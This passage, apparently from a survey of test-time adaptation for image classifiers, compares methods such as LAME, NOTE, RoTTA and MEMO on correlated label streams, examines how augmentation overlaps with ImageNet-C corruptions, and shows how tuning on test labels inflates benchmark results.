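The shared update is a more likely cause of MEMO's 0.1% error on clean CIFAR-10 with strongly skewed labels. If most images in a batch are dogs, most gradients push the model toward "dog", and after enough steps it gives the remaining images the same label. That label is almost always right when the batch contains a single class. Zhao and colleagues attribute MEMO's success to adapting to individual images, but that should help just as much when the images are shuffled.

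The true labels probably still contribute, since they let TTAB reject an update that pushes the whole batch toward the wrong class. A run with a fixed number of steps would measure this contribution. Without one, 12.7% is best read as an estimate of the error the shared update could achieve with ideal stopping. A user without labels should expect a higher error.

### LAME: correcting the predictions

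Boudiaf and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct only its predictions. Their method, LAME, assumes that images with similar features probably belong to the same class. If $q_{ik}$ is the source model's probability that image $i$ belongs to class $k$, and $w_{ij}$ measures how similar images $i$ and $j$ are, LAME repeats the update

$$z_{ik}\;\propto\; q_{ik}\,\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{jk}\Big)$$

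until the corrected probabilities $z_{ik}$ stop changing. Suppose that the source model gives an image a 40% probability of being a dog and 60% of being a cat, and that its neighbors, with a total weight of 1, are all clearly dogs. The update multiplies the dog's probability by $e\approx2.72$ before rescaling, which raises it to 64%. In a correlated stream, an image's neighbors are often of the same class, so their votes are useful.

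Boudiaf and colleagues tested LAME on three correlated streams, two of them made from video. It improved accuracy by 6.7 points on average, and by up to 15 points on class-ordered photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers. On shuffled, balanced images it did not help, and in the worst cases its accuracy was about 0.5 points below the source model's. LAME starts from the source model's predictions, so it can do little when a corruption makes most of them wrong.

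### NOTE: a new layer and a balanced memory

Gong and colleagues address both the statistics and the learning. Their method, NOTE, replaces each batch-normalization layer with one that starts from the stored training statistics and corrects them separately for each image. If the image's own mean is $\tilde\mu$ and the stored mean is $\bar\mu$, the layer uses

$$\mu=\bar\mu+\psi(\tilde\mu-\bar\mu;\,4s),\qquad s=\frac{\bar\sigma}{\sqrt L},$$

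where $L$ is the number of positions in the feature map. The function $\psi$ returns zero if the difference is smaller than $4s$, and otherwise reduces its size by $4s$. The layer treats the variance in a similar way. Small differences between images thus survive, and the other images in the batch have no influence.

NOTE learns from a memory of 64 test images, which it balances by predicted class because it has no labels. When the memory is full, a new image from a class that is not among the most common there replaces a random image from the most common class. A new image from the most common class may replace an older one of the same class, with a probability that keeps the selection spread over time. After every 64 test images, NOTE updates the statistics and takes an entropy step on the memory instead of the latest batch.

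Gong and colleagues compared the methods on a ResNet-18. The table gives their error rates.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, correlated | CIFAR-100-C, shuffled | CIFAR-100-C, correlated | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, sorted |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Source model | 42.3 | 42.3 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 21.6 | 73.4 | 46.6 | 65.0 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 | 40.3 | 66.9 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
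| LAME | 44.1 | 36.2 | 68.8 | 63.3 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 70.3 | 80.6 |

NOTE is almost as accurate on correlated CIFAR streams as on shuffled ones. But on ImageNet-C, sorting the images raises its error by 10.3 points. This may be because its memory holds only 64 images, too few to represent all 1,000 classes.

The balanced memory can increase error when the labels are already shuffled. Gong and colleagues also tested a version that learns directly from each batch, with a learning rate ten times as high. Its error on shuffled images was 17.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 41.0% on CIFAR-100-C, 2.5 and 5.4 points lower than the full method's. On ImageNet-C, its error was 1.4 points higher.

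NOTE also needs a different source model, since its layer has to be in place during training or fine-tuning. Without any learning at test time, a network with the new layer has an error of 24.6% on CIFAR-10-C in either order, against 42.3% for the ordinary source model. This reduction accounts for more than four fifths of NOTE's total improvement on the correlated stream. The memory also helps without the new layer, reaching 27.5% error with ordinary batch normalization. In TTAB, Zhao and colleagues measured an error of 25.7% for NOTE with ordinary layers and 21.8% with its own.

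### RoTTA and DELTA

*Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, by Yuan, Xie and Li, combines correlated labels with a sequence of changing corruptions. Its method, RoTTA, normalizes with a running average of the statistics, which it updates from a class-balanced memory. Recent images with confident predictions are more likely to stay in the memory. A student network learns from a slowly changing teacher, and older images count for less. A new image has a weight of 0.50, which falls to 0.27 after 64 test images in the memory.

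| Method | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|--|--|--|
| Source model | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 75.2 | 52.9 |
| Tent | 86.0 | 92.8 |
| LAME | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| NOTE | 31.1 | 73.8 |
| RoTTA | 25.2 | 35.0 |

NOTE's error on CIFAR-100-C rises from 45.7% on the first corruption to 98.2% on the last, so a method that handles correlated labels can still collapse when the corruption keeps changing.

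RoTTA depends on all three of its parts. On CIFAR-10-C, Yuan and colleagues measured an error of 75.4% when they normalized with the current batch's statistics, 47.1% when they removed the memory, and 78.2% when they replaced the teacher and student with plain entropy minimization. RoTTA's conservative design is less useful on shuffled labels. In the ImageNet-C sequence that Sójka and colleagues ran once, RoTTA was only 1.0 point more accurate than batch-norm adaptation and 4.4 points less accurate than CoTTA.

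*DELTA* (2023) identifies the same two problems and adds two components to existing methods to address them. The first improves the estimated normalization statistics, which otherwise depend entirely on the current test images. The second reweights images during learning to counter the bias toward dominant classes. The paper tests the method on three common datasets in four scenarios, covering both shuffled and correlated streams in one evaluation.

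ROID instead uses the skew to adjust its predictions. As *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) explains, it estimates the class mix from the average prediction $\hat p$ and smooths it:

$$\bar p=\frac{\hat p+\gamma}{1+\gamma K},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the smoothing. With ten classes and $\gamma=0.1$, an estimated share of 90% becomes 50%. The smoothing is stronger when the batch looks balanced, so that chance differences between classes have little effect.

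### Correlated labels and CLIP

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested recent methods for CLIP on Dirichlet streams and on a stream in which each class appears in one unbroken block. Most methods stayed close to the accuracy of unadapted CLIP. They gained nothing from the pattern in the labels and became less accurate as the labels became more correlated.

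Huang and colleagues suggest that CLIP's broad knowledge of visual concepts protects it. The network and the methods probably matter too, because their standard CLIP model is a vision transformer, whose layer normalization doesn't mix images, and many of the methods leave its parameters unchanged. But adaptation can still reduce the accuracy of a network without batch normalization. Across the seven test scenarios of Boudiaf and colleagues, three of which were correlated, Tent reduced a vision transformer's average accuracy from 67.7% to 54.0%.

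Two methods designed for correlated streams, StatA and MOON, did benefit from the pattern. They classify the images of a batch jointly, and on the fully separated stream StatA reached 53.5% accuracy and MOON 71.0%. Long blocks of one class can therefore inflate the accuracy of methods that assume neighboring images share a class, just as shuffling can for methods that assume a balanced batch.

### Whether Dirichlet streams are realistic

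The best check is a stream with a natural order. Gong and colleagues used KITTI, a set of video frames recorded from a car, and cropped each frame to its largest object. They trained on the original frames and tested on 7,800 frames with simulated rain. The source model had an error of 12.3%. Batch-norm adaptation raised it to 35.4% and Tent to 39.6%, while LAME and NOTE reduced it slightly, to 11.3% and 10.9%. Batch-norm adaptation also raised the error on two sets of readings from wearable sensors and smartphones, but only by about 6 points each.

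The loss on KITTI is 23 points, compared with 31 on the Dirichlet version of CIFAR-10-C in the same paper. The problem therefore also occurs without Dirichlet streams, and they don't seem to exaggerate it much for a camera on a car. The comparison is rough because the simulated rain, although very heavy, raises the source model's error by only about 5 points, leaving far less error to remove.

Dirichlet streams are still artificial in several ways, and these do not all make the test harder:

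- **Different objects.** A block of dogs consists of photographs of different dogs in different places. Consecutive video frames often show the same dog against the same background, so they share more than their class.
- **Equal totals.** Every class is still equally common over the whole stream, which makes it easier for a memory to collect a balanced sample. In real use, some classes may be rare throughout. Boudiaf and colleagues therefore also tested streams with a few common classes and many rare ones.
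- **Block length.** At very low values of $\alpha$, or when the images are sorted, a class may appear in one long block and never return. That might suit an inspection camera on a production line, but hardly a car in a city.

Gong and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both found that larger batches reduced the errors of most methods on correlated streams, because such batches contain more classes. A system that can wait for a larger batch may avoid part of the problem, but it will answer more slowly.

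A fair test would report results at several levels of correlation, including the shuffled stream, and the typical number of classes in a batch. For streams with long blocks, it would also include a simple control that labels every image in a batch with the class the source model predicts most often in that batch. If a method does no better than this control, its gain may come from the order of the labels alone. When a paper reports only shuffled results, readers can check whether the method normalizes with the current batch and whether it learns from consecutive images. Batch-norm adaptation does the first, Tent does both, and both methods fail on most of the correlated streams above.

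## Overlap between the corruptions and data augmentation

Researchers routinely use data augmentation, which means they also train image classifiers on altered copies of the training images, such as flipped, cropped or rotated ones. This teaches a classifier to keep the same label when an image changes in these ways. Some kinds of augmentation greatly reduce error on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-C, but if the altered copies look like the test corruptions, the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of corruption.

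### Different operations, similar images

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions, so designers of augmentation schemes usually leave them out. AugMix, a widely used scheme, applies random chains of simple transforms to copies of an image and blends the copies. Its transforms include none of the 15 corruptions.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed why this precaution is not enough. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks on superimposed copies of images, using a single type of transform for each network, and tested them on motion blur. None had trained on motion blur, but those trained with geometric transforms did much better than a network trained on clean images. Color transforms brought no improvement.

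The reason is simple arithmetic. If $x(u)$ is the brightness at position $u$ in a row of pixels, superimposing $K$ copies shifted by $d_1,\dots,d_K$ pixels gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}x(u-d_k).$$

With shifts of 0, 1 and 2 pixels, every pixel becomes the average of three neighboring pixels, which is a short horizontal motion blur. Random shifts produce a similar but less even blur.

Another example is solarizing, which inverts all pixels above a brightness threshold. With a low threshold, many dark pixels turn bright. Impulse noise also puts bright pixels where they don't belong, but at random.

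### Minimal sample distance

To measure such similarities, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of a network trained with only ordinary augmentation. If $\hat f(x)$ is the list of values in that layer for image $x$, they describe a transform $t$ by the average change it causes:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Two transforms are similar if they change these values in similar ways, even if they alter individual pixels differently. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme $p_a$ and a corruption $p_c$ is then

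$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\Big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\Big\rVert ,$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is a random sample of transforms from the scheme. They used 100,000 of these, along with 100 images and 100 random versions of each corruption.

The formula uses the closest transform instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. Suppose impulse noise lies at 0 on a line, motion blur lies at 10, and an augmentation scheme uses impulse noise 10% of the time and motion blur otherwise. The scheme's average is 9, far from impulse noise, but its minimal distance to impulse noise is 0. In an experiment with this kind of mixture, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

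For their main test, Mintun and colleagues started with nine simple transforms that AugMix also uses. Five are geometric (rotation, plus shearing and shifting in two directions each) and four change colors (solarize, equalize, autocontrast and posterize). Each of the $2^9=512$ subsets defines a scheme. They trained a network with each scheme and compared its error on each CIFAR-10-C corruption with the scheme's distance from that corruption.

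For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Using a different network to measure the distances gave similar results.

A correlation alone does not show that similarity lowers the error. Schemes with more transforms produce more varied images, which tends to shorten the minimal distance, and variety might lower the error for other reasons. But single transforms bring a scheme closer to particular corruptions. Adding solarize brings it much closer to impulse noise and hardly changes its distance from motion blur, while horizontal shifts do the opposite.

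A second experiment shows that a small number of transforms similar to the test corruptions is enough to match full AugMix. AugMix training normally uses about 5 million different random transforms, but Mintun and colleagues matched its accuracy with a fixed set of about 1,000. With only the 100 or so transforms closest to the test corruptions, accuracy was about 1 point higher than with full AugMix. Choosing the most distant ones lowered it by about 5 points.

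### ImageNet-C-bar

If augmentation helps because it resembles the test corruptions, it should help less on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar and a CIFAR-10 version to test this.

1. They adapted 30 filters and noise patterns from software available online, each at 10 severities that leave the image recognizable to people.
2. They assembled 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with 10 corruptions at five severities. A network with ordinary augmentation had to have an average error within 1 point of its error on ImageNet-C.
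3. They measured each candidate's distance from ImageNet-C by finding the most similar original corruption for every new one:

$$d=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim \text{new}}\Big[\min_{c'\in \text{ImageNet-C}}\lVert \bar f(c)-\bar f(c')\rVert\Big],$$

   where $\bar f$ is a corruption's average feature change.
4. They kept the 10 corruptions that contributed most to this distance on average.

Without the difficulty matching in step 2, the search might have picked the harshest corruptions, because stronger corruptions are probably also farther away. Mintun and colleagues fixed the procedure before looking at the results of any augmentation scheme. The selected corruptions include checkerboards, plasma patterns, sine waves and sparkles.

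The table shows their results for a ResNet-50, averaged over all severities. The last three columns are calculated from the errors.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, C-bar | Improvement, ImageNet-C | Improvement, C-bar | Share kept |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Ordinary augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
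| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian are almost tied on ImageNet-C but differ by 4.2 points on C-bar. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of an image, so it closely resembles ImageNet-C's noise corruptions and little else. AugMix produces a wider range of changes, as does DeepAugment, which distorts images inside another neural network.

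The new corruptions are not simply harder. The error with ordinary augmentation barely changes. Mintun and colleagues also tested five pretrained models that don't rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness, and the models' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points.

But similarity doesn't explain everything. Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in artistic styles, which looks unlike any of the original corruptions, yet it keeps only a third of its improvement on C-bar. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it mainly helps with fine-grained patterns, which are less common there.

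The broader schemes keep much of their benefit. On the CIFAR-10 version, AugMix's error rises from 11.1% to 16.0%, but ordinary augmentation's error is about 27% on both benchmarks, so AugMix keeps 70% of its improvement. Mintun and colleagues are optimistic because a simple transform can protect against many complicated corruptions that resemble it, and because adding dissimilar transforms to a scheme reduces accuracy only slightly.

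The share of AugMix's improvement that carries over to ImageNet-C-bar may still be too high. Almost half of the improvement there comes from one corruption, blue-noise sampling, on which AugMix's error is 25 points lower than that of ordinary augmentation. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this corruption is conceptually similar to impulse noise and that their measure may have misjudged it. Without blue-noise sampling and checkerboards, AugMix's improvement falls from 5.3 to 3.1 points.

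### Overlap in the source model

Overlap can flatter adaptation when it comes from the adaptation method, but not when it comes from the source model's training. A source model trained on images that resemble the corruptions scores better before adaptation. Researchers measure the gain from that score, so this overlap can make adaptation look less useful. If the adaptation method alters test images in ways that resemble the corruptions, any benefit from those alterations counts as part of the method's gain.

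Augmentation and batch-norm adaptation partly solve the same problem. Mintun and colleagues took a network trained with ordinary augmentation and, without further training, replaced its stored batch-norm means and variances with ones computed on augmented images. Error on corrupted images tended to be lower when the augmentation more closely resembled the corruption, although the correlation was weaker than when networks were fully trained with the augmentation. Part of the benefit of augmentation therefore seems to come from stored statistics that already suit corrupted images, which leaves less for adaptation to correct.

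Schneider and colleagues applied batch-norm adaptation to several ResNet-50 models trained with such data augmentation schemes. The table gives accuracy over all severities of ImageNet-C. ANT trains a network on noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible.

| Training | No adaptation | Batch-norm adaptation | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 50.7 | 11.5 | 19% |
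| Stylized-ImageNet | 45.2 | 53.1 | 7.9 | 14% |
| ANT | 50.4 | 58.0 | 7.6 | 15% |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 59.8 | 11.4 | 22% |
| DeepAugment | 52.6 | 61.2 | 8.6 | 18% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 58.1 | 64.5 | 6.4 | 15% |

Adaptation helps all six models, but it helps four of the five robust ones less than the ordinarily trained one. With ANT the gain is a third smaller, probably because adaptation would otherwise help most on noise. The exception is AugMix, which alone raises accuracy by 9.1 points. Adaptation alone raises it by 11.5 points, and the two together raise it by 20.6, the sum of the separate gains. When DeepAugment and AugMix are combined, the separate gains from this training and from adaptation add up to 30.4 points, but using both raises accuracy by only 25.3.

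Results in *MEMO* suggest that augmentation reduces the gain from test-time adaptation only if it makes the model more robust to corruption before adaptation. Tent lowers the mean corruption error of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 22.3 points, from 76.7% to 54.4%. Training the model by exchanging patches and feature statistics between images barely lowers the error before adaptation, to 74.8%, and Tent then lowers it by 20.8 points, nearly as much as for the ordinary model. With DeepAugment and AugMix, the error before adaptation is 53.6%, and Tent lowers it by only 10.1 points, to 43.5%.

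Without adaptation, that last model performs slightly better than the ordinary ResNet-50 with Tent. It also needs no batches of similar images and can't collapse. But the comparison favors augmentation, because only about half of the model's improvement carries over to ImageNet-C-bar.

Zhao and colleagues found a stronger effect on CIFAR-10-C. They trained networks with five kinds of augmentation, then adapted checkpoints saved at different stages of training. Adaptation only marginally improved networks trained with AugMix or with PixMix, which blends photographs with fractals and similar pictures. Three network designs, including a small transformer, showed the same pattern.

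They conclude that augmentation that improves robustness can be bad for test-time adaptation. Such augmentation can reduce the gain from adaptation, but the conclusion is misleading about accuracy, because the fully trained AugMix and PixMix networks were still the most accurate after adaptation. These networks are the better choice for users, even though adaptation improves them less.

The difference from Schneider and colleagues' AugMix result may arise because AugMix leaves less error for adaptation to remove on CIFAR-10-C than on ImageNet-C. In Mintun and colleagues' tests, AugMix reduced the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 27.0% to 11.1%. On ImageNet-C, the AugMix model still misclassifies more than half of the images.

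### The augmented model in the CIFAR-100-C test

Overlap in the source model also affects one of the standard tests. In the CoTTA paper, Wang and colleagues took their CIFAR-100 network, a ResNeXt-29, from the paper that introduced AugMix. Later work, including *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, also uses it. The usual CIFAR-10 network seems to have had ordinary training, because its error averaged over the five severities is 26.6%, close to the 27.0% that Mintun and colleagues measured with ordinary augmentation and far from AugMix's 11.1%.

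Wang and colleagues' error rates at severity 5 show how much the two tests differ:

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, source | CIFAR-10-C, batch-norm adaptation | CIFAR-100-C, source | CIFAR-100-C, batch-norm adaptation |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Gaussian noise | 72.3 | 28.1 | 73.0 | 42.1 |
| Impulse noise | 72.9 | 36.3 | 39.4 | 42.7 |
| Defocus blur | 46.9 | 12.8 | 29.3 | 27.6 |
| Motion blur | 34.8 | 14.2 | 30.8 | 29.7 |
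| Pixelation | 58.5 | 19.7 | 74.7 | 32.9 |
| Mean of all 15 | 43.5 | 20.4 | 46.4 | 35.4 |

Solarizing an image resembles impulse noise, and superimposing shifted copies of it resembles motion blur. Impulse noise is the hardest corruption for the CIFAR-10 network but one of the easier ones for the CIFAR-100 network, whose performance on it gets worse with batch-norm adaptation. On motion blur, adaptation gains 20.6 points in one test and 1.1 in the other. Gaussian noise, shot noise, contrast and pixelation account for three quarters of the gain on CIFAR-100-C.

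The datasets and networks differ too, so AugMix may not explain the whole contrast, but other experiments suggest it explains much of it. Gong and colleagues' ResNet-18 had about the same source error as the usual network on CIFAR-10-C, but its source error on CIFAR-100-C was 20 points higher than the AugMix model's. Batch-norm adaptation then reduced the ResNet-18's error by about 20 points on both datasets.

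Readers can often spot an augmented source model from the source error in the first row of a results table. At severity 5, a source error near 46% on CIFAR-100-C suggests the AugMix network, while Zhao and colleagues measured 68.7% for a network with ordinary augmentation. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training has an error of about 82%. A low source error can have other causes, such as pretraining on a very large dataset, which also reduces the gain from adaptation.

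### Overlap in the adaptation step

Batch-norm adaptation and Tent use the test images as they are, so they have no overlap of this second kind, whereas CoTTA and MEMO alter the images.

When the source model is unsure about an image, CoTTA's teacher averages its predictions over 32 randomly altered copies. Several of the changes are close to benchmark corruptions:

| CoTTA's augmentation | Related corruptions |
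|--|--|
| Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise; shot noise is similar |
| Gaussian blur | Gaussian blur (holdout); defocus blur is similar |
| Color jitter | Brightness and contrast; saturate (holdout) |
| Random shifts, rotations and scaling | No direct match |
| Horizontal flip | None |

Adding CoTTA's components one at a time on CIFAR-10-C showed that the augmented copies reduced the average error from 18.3% to 17.4%. The complete method reached 16.2%, so the copies account for about a fifth of its 4.2-point lead over batch-norm adaptation. Some of that fifth presumably comes from flips and shifts, which match no corruption, so the overlap probably explains less than a fifth of the lead.

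Overlap also only partly explains which corruptions improve. The three noise types account for about 70% of the improvement, with 4.8 points on impulse noise alone, and glass blur accounts for most of the rest. But defocus blur, contrast and brightness do not improve, although the list contains close matches for each. On brightness, the source model may have been too confident for CoTTA to use the copies. On noisy images, Gaussian blur may help because it smooths out the noise.

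MEMO uses AugMix to make altered copies of each test image, then adapts the model so that its average prediction over the copies becomes more confident. Zhang, Levine and Finn argue in *MEMO* that AugMix avoids augmentations similar to the test corruptions. That is true of the individual operations, but Mintun and colleagues measured distances showing that the resulting images can still be similar to the corrupted ones.

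Zhang and colleagues also replaced AugMix with ordinary crops and flips. MEMO's gain on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all severities, fell from 2.9 to 2.3 points, so about a fifth of the gain depends on AugMix. On clean CIFAR-10 images and on the new photographs of CIFAR-10.1, crops and flips worked slightly better than AugMix. Overlap between AugMix and the corruptions would produce this pattern, but so would a general advantage of stronger augmentation on damaged images. The network had been trained only with ordinary augmentation, so AugMix's benefit might be larger for a more robust source model.

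An augmentation that resembles a corruption can help in training but hurt at test time. During training, the network receives a clean photograph, an altered copy and the correct label, so superimposed shifts of the image teach it about blur. At test time, there is no label and the image is already blurred, so the same alteration adds more blur and makes the image harder to recognize. At severity 5, MEMO raises the error on defocus blur from 24.1% to 26.4% and slightly raises it on motion and zoom blur. Averaging predictions over AugMix copies without adapting the model gives even higher error on all three.

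Overlap in the adaptation step can therefore inflate a method's results, but by at most 0.9 points for CoTTA and 0.6 for MEMO. This overlap cannot account for the large gains of batch-norm adaptation and Tent.

### Adaptation on dissimilar corruptions

Running the same adaptation methods on ImageNet-C-bar would be the most direct check. One published result comes from *Back to the Source* (2022), which introduces DDA, a method that changes the test image instead of the classifier. DDA adds Gaussian noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. A blurred version of the input guides this process to preserve the content. DDA then averages the classifier's predictions for the original and cleaned images.

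The table gives accuracies at severity 5, with the same settings on both benchmarks. Swin-T is a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T is a more recent convolutional network.

| Classifier | ImageNet-C, source | ImageNet-C, DDA | C-bar, source | C-bar, DDA |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7 | 29.7 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Swin-T | 33.1 | 40.0 | 44.2 | 43.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3 | 44.2 | 47.2 | 46.3 |

On the C-bar corruptions, DDA's gain with the ResNet-50 falls from 11.0 points to 3.6, and with the other two classifiers it becomes a small loss. All three source models are more accurate on these corruptions, although the paper describes them as more difficult. The ResNet-50 still misclassifies about three quarters of the C-bar images, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the drop either.

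A more likely reason is that DDA is especially good at removing noise. *GDA* (2024) tested a version of DDA on each group of ImageNet-C corruptions. That version raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on noise from 23.6% to 33.4%, but lowered it on the other three groups by 2.2 to 5.4 points. So a method can suit the benchmark's mix of corruptions without using any of them as augmentation.

DDA's results provide little evidence about methods that update the classifier. There appear to be no published ImageNet-C-bar results for batch-norm adaptation, Tent, CoTTA or MEMO. Recent papers that go beyond the 15 corruptions tend to use other kinds of shift. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), for example, adds test sets with artistic renditions and misleading backgrounds, but not C-bar.

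Batch-norm adaptation and Tent use no augmentations that could resemble the test corruptions, so overlap gives no reason to expect their gains to shrink on C-bar. The gains could still shrink if the new corruptions affect feature maps in ways that a mean and a variance don't capture. Mintun and colleagues needed up to six hours on 80 processors to generate the ImageNet images for one corruption at one severity. For CIFAR-10, generating them took at most about eight minutes on 40 processors, so all 50 conditions would take less than seven hours.

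## Tuning, baselines and computing time

Even with the same images, image order and source model, a method can look better because of how researchers choose its settings, which simpler methods they compare it with, and how much computing time they allow it.

### Tuning on the test itself

Every adaptation method has settings that someone must fix in advance, such as the learning rate and the number of gradient steps per batch. Zhao and colleagues counted one to six per method, including two for Tent and six for EATA. In ordinary training, researchers choose such settings by measuring accuracy on labeled validation images. They can't do this for a deployed model, because the images it adapts to are unlabeled.

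The 15 test corruptions in these benchmarks are public and their files include labels, so a researcher can run a method at many settings and publish the best score. That score relies on information that a user of the method wouldn't have.

To find out how much the settings matter, Zhao and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, using five learning rates and one to five steps per batch. The table shows the accuracy for some of these combinations.

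| Learning rate | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0.0005 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| 0.001 | 69.6 | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| 0.005 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| 0.01 | 66.7 | 38.5 | 30.5 |
| 0.05 | 26.7 | 16.9 | 19.4 |

Tent's original setting for CIFAR is a learning rate of 0.001 with one step. Choosing the best combination of learning rate and step count instead adds 4.1 points, which is enough to change a comparison between methods. SHOT reaches 74.0% at Tent's original setting, 4.4 points more than Tent, but its lead is only 0.4 points when both methods use their best settings. Good settings can also be close to very bad ones. At a learning rate of 0.005, going from one step to five lowers Tent's accuracy from 73.3% to 33.7%.

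Tuning is difficult even with true labels. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues let SHOT take many steps on each batch and used the labels to keep whichever version of the model did best on it. Accuracy rose over the first several batches and then fell quickly, because a model that suits the current batch may be a poor starting point for the next. Their benchmark therefore combines this selection with the search over learning rates and step counts mentioned earlier.

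Papers that introduce methods are often less explicit about how they chose their settings. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) lists 11 papers that give their final settings but no selection strategy. Including the Tent paper on that list seems a little harsh, because Wang and colleagues started from the settings used to train the source model, lowered the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, and stated that they did not tune with labeled target data.

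Papers often run older methods with their published settings, as *SPeaR* (2026) does for all its baselines. This saves computing time and avoids tuning the methods on the test data, but it can put them at a disadvantage. On four ImageNet-C corruptions, Alfarra and colleagues measured an average error for Tent of 53.9% at a learning rate of 0.0002, 52.8% at 0.0003 and 52.2% at 0.0004. The published rate of 0.00025 is therefore probably about a point worse than the best one they tried. The loss can be much larger on a new network. On one vision transformer, halving Tent's rate raised accuracy by almost 10 points.

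### Choosing settings without test labels

Cygert and colleagues tested what happens when researchers have to choose without the test labels. They ran each method with eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, plus eight more for SAR and EATA, which have additional settings. They then compared several ways of picking a winner:

- **Source accuracy:** the adapted model's accuracy on labeled images from the original, uncorrupted dataset.
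- **Another dataset:** the setting that works best on a different labeled benchmark. For ImageNet-C, this was CIFAR-100-C.
- **Consistency:** how little the predictions change when the test images are slightly altered.
- **Entropy:** how confident the predictions are.
- **100 labels:** accuracy on 100 randomly chosen test images.

The table gives the accuracies on ImageNet-C at severity 5, where the source model reaches 18.0%.

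| Method | All test labels | 100 labels | Source accuracy | Another dataset | Consistency | Entropy |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Tent | 31.4 | 30.3 | 28.0 | 31.1 | 29.8 | 1.5 |
| EATA | 36.0 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 14.6 | 23.4 | 2.0 |
| SAR | 31.3 | 30.9 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 8.4 |
| AdaContrast | 33.3 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 31.8 | 3.9 | 33.3 |
| MEMO | 25.0 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 22.6 |

When hyperparameters are chosen using all test labels, EATA is 4.6 points ahead of Tent. Its lead shrinks to 0.9 points when they are chosen by source accuracy, and it falls 16.5 points behind when they are taken from CIFAR-100-C. One reason may be that the best value for EATA's limit on the similarity between predictions depends on the number of classes.

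The ranking also changes with the tuning criterion when results are averaged over five datasets, three of which contain no artificial corruptions. EATA ranks second of seven methods when tuned with test labels but last when tuned by entropy. Tent ranks sixth with test labels but second when tuned by consistency. A method with more settings can gain more from tuning with test labels, but it can also be mistuned in more ways without them.

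Entropy fails as a tuning criterion for Tent, EATA and SAR because these methods minimize it, so a collapsed model can get a perfect score. The consistency criterion fails in the same way for AdaContrast, which learns mainly by making predictions consistent. Cygert and colleagues therefore recommend a criterion that differs from the method's own objective.

A few labels help a great deal in choosing settings. At 30% accuracy, an estimate from 100 labeled images has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The estimate is too imprecise to separate two good settings but precise enough to reject one that has collapsed. In most of the experiments, tuning with 100 labels found a setting whose accuracy was within a point of the best.

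Tuning is easier under the standard protocol than it would be in long use. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C stream ten times, Tent's accuracy with the setting taken from ImageNet-C fell from 59.6% on the single pass to 28.7%, below the source model's 53.6%. Choosing by source accuracy still gave the best of the eight settings, at 60.4%.

The results also depend on batch size. Most of these experiments used batches of 10, far smaller than usual. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent with settings chosen by entropy had an accuracy of 5.3% with batches of 10 but 66.1% with batches of 128, close to the 67.6% it reached with settings chosen using test labels. The usual large batches thus remove much of the risk of tuning Tent by entropy. EATA remained sensitive to the selection method, with an accuracy of 44.5% using entropy and 68.2% using test labels.

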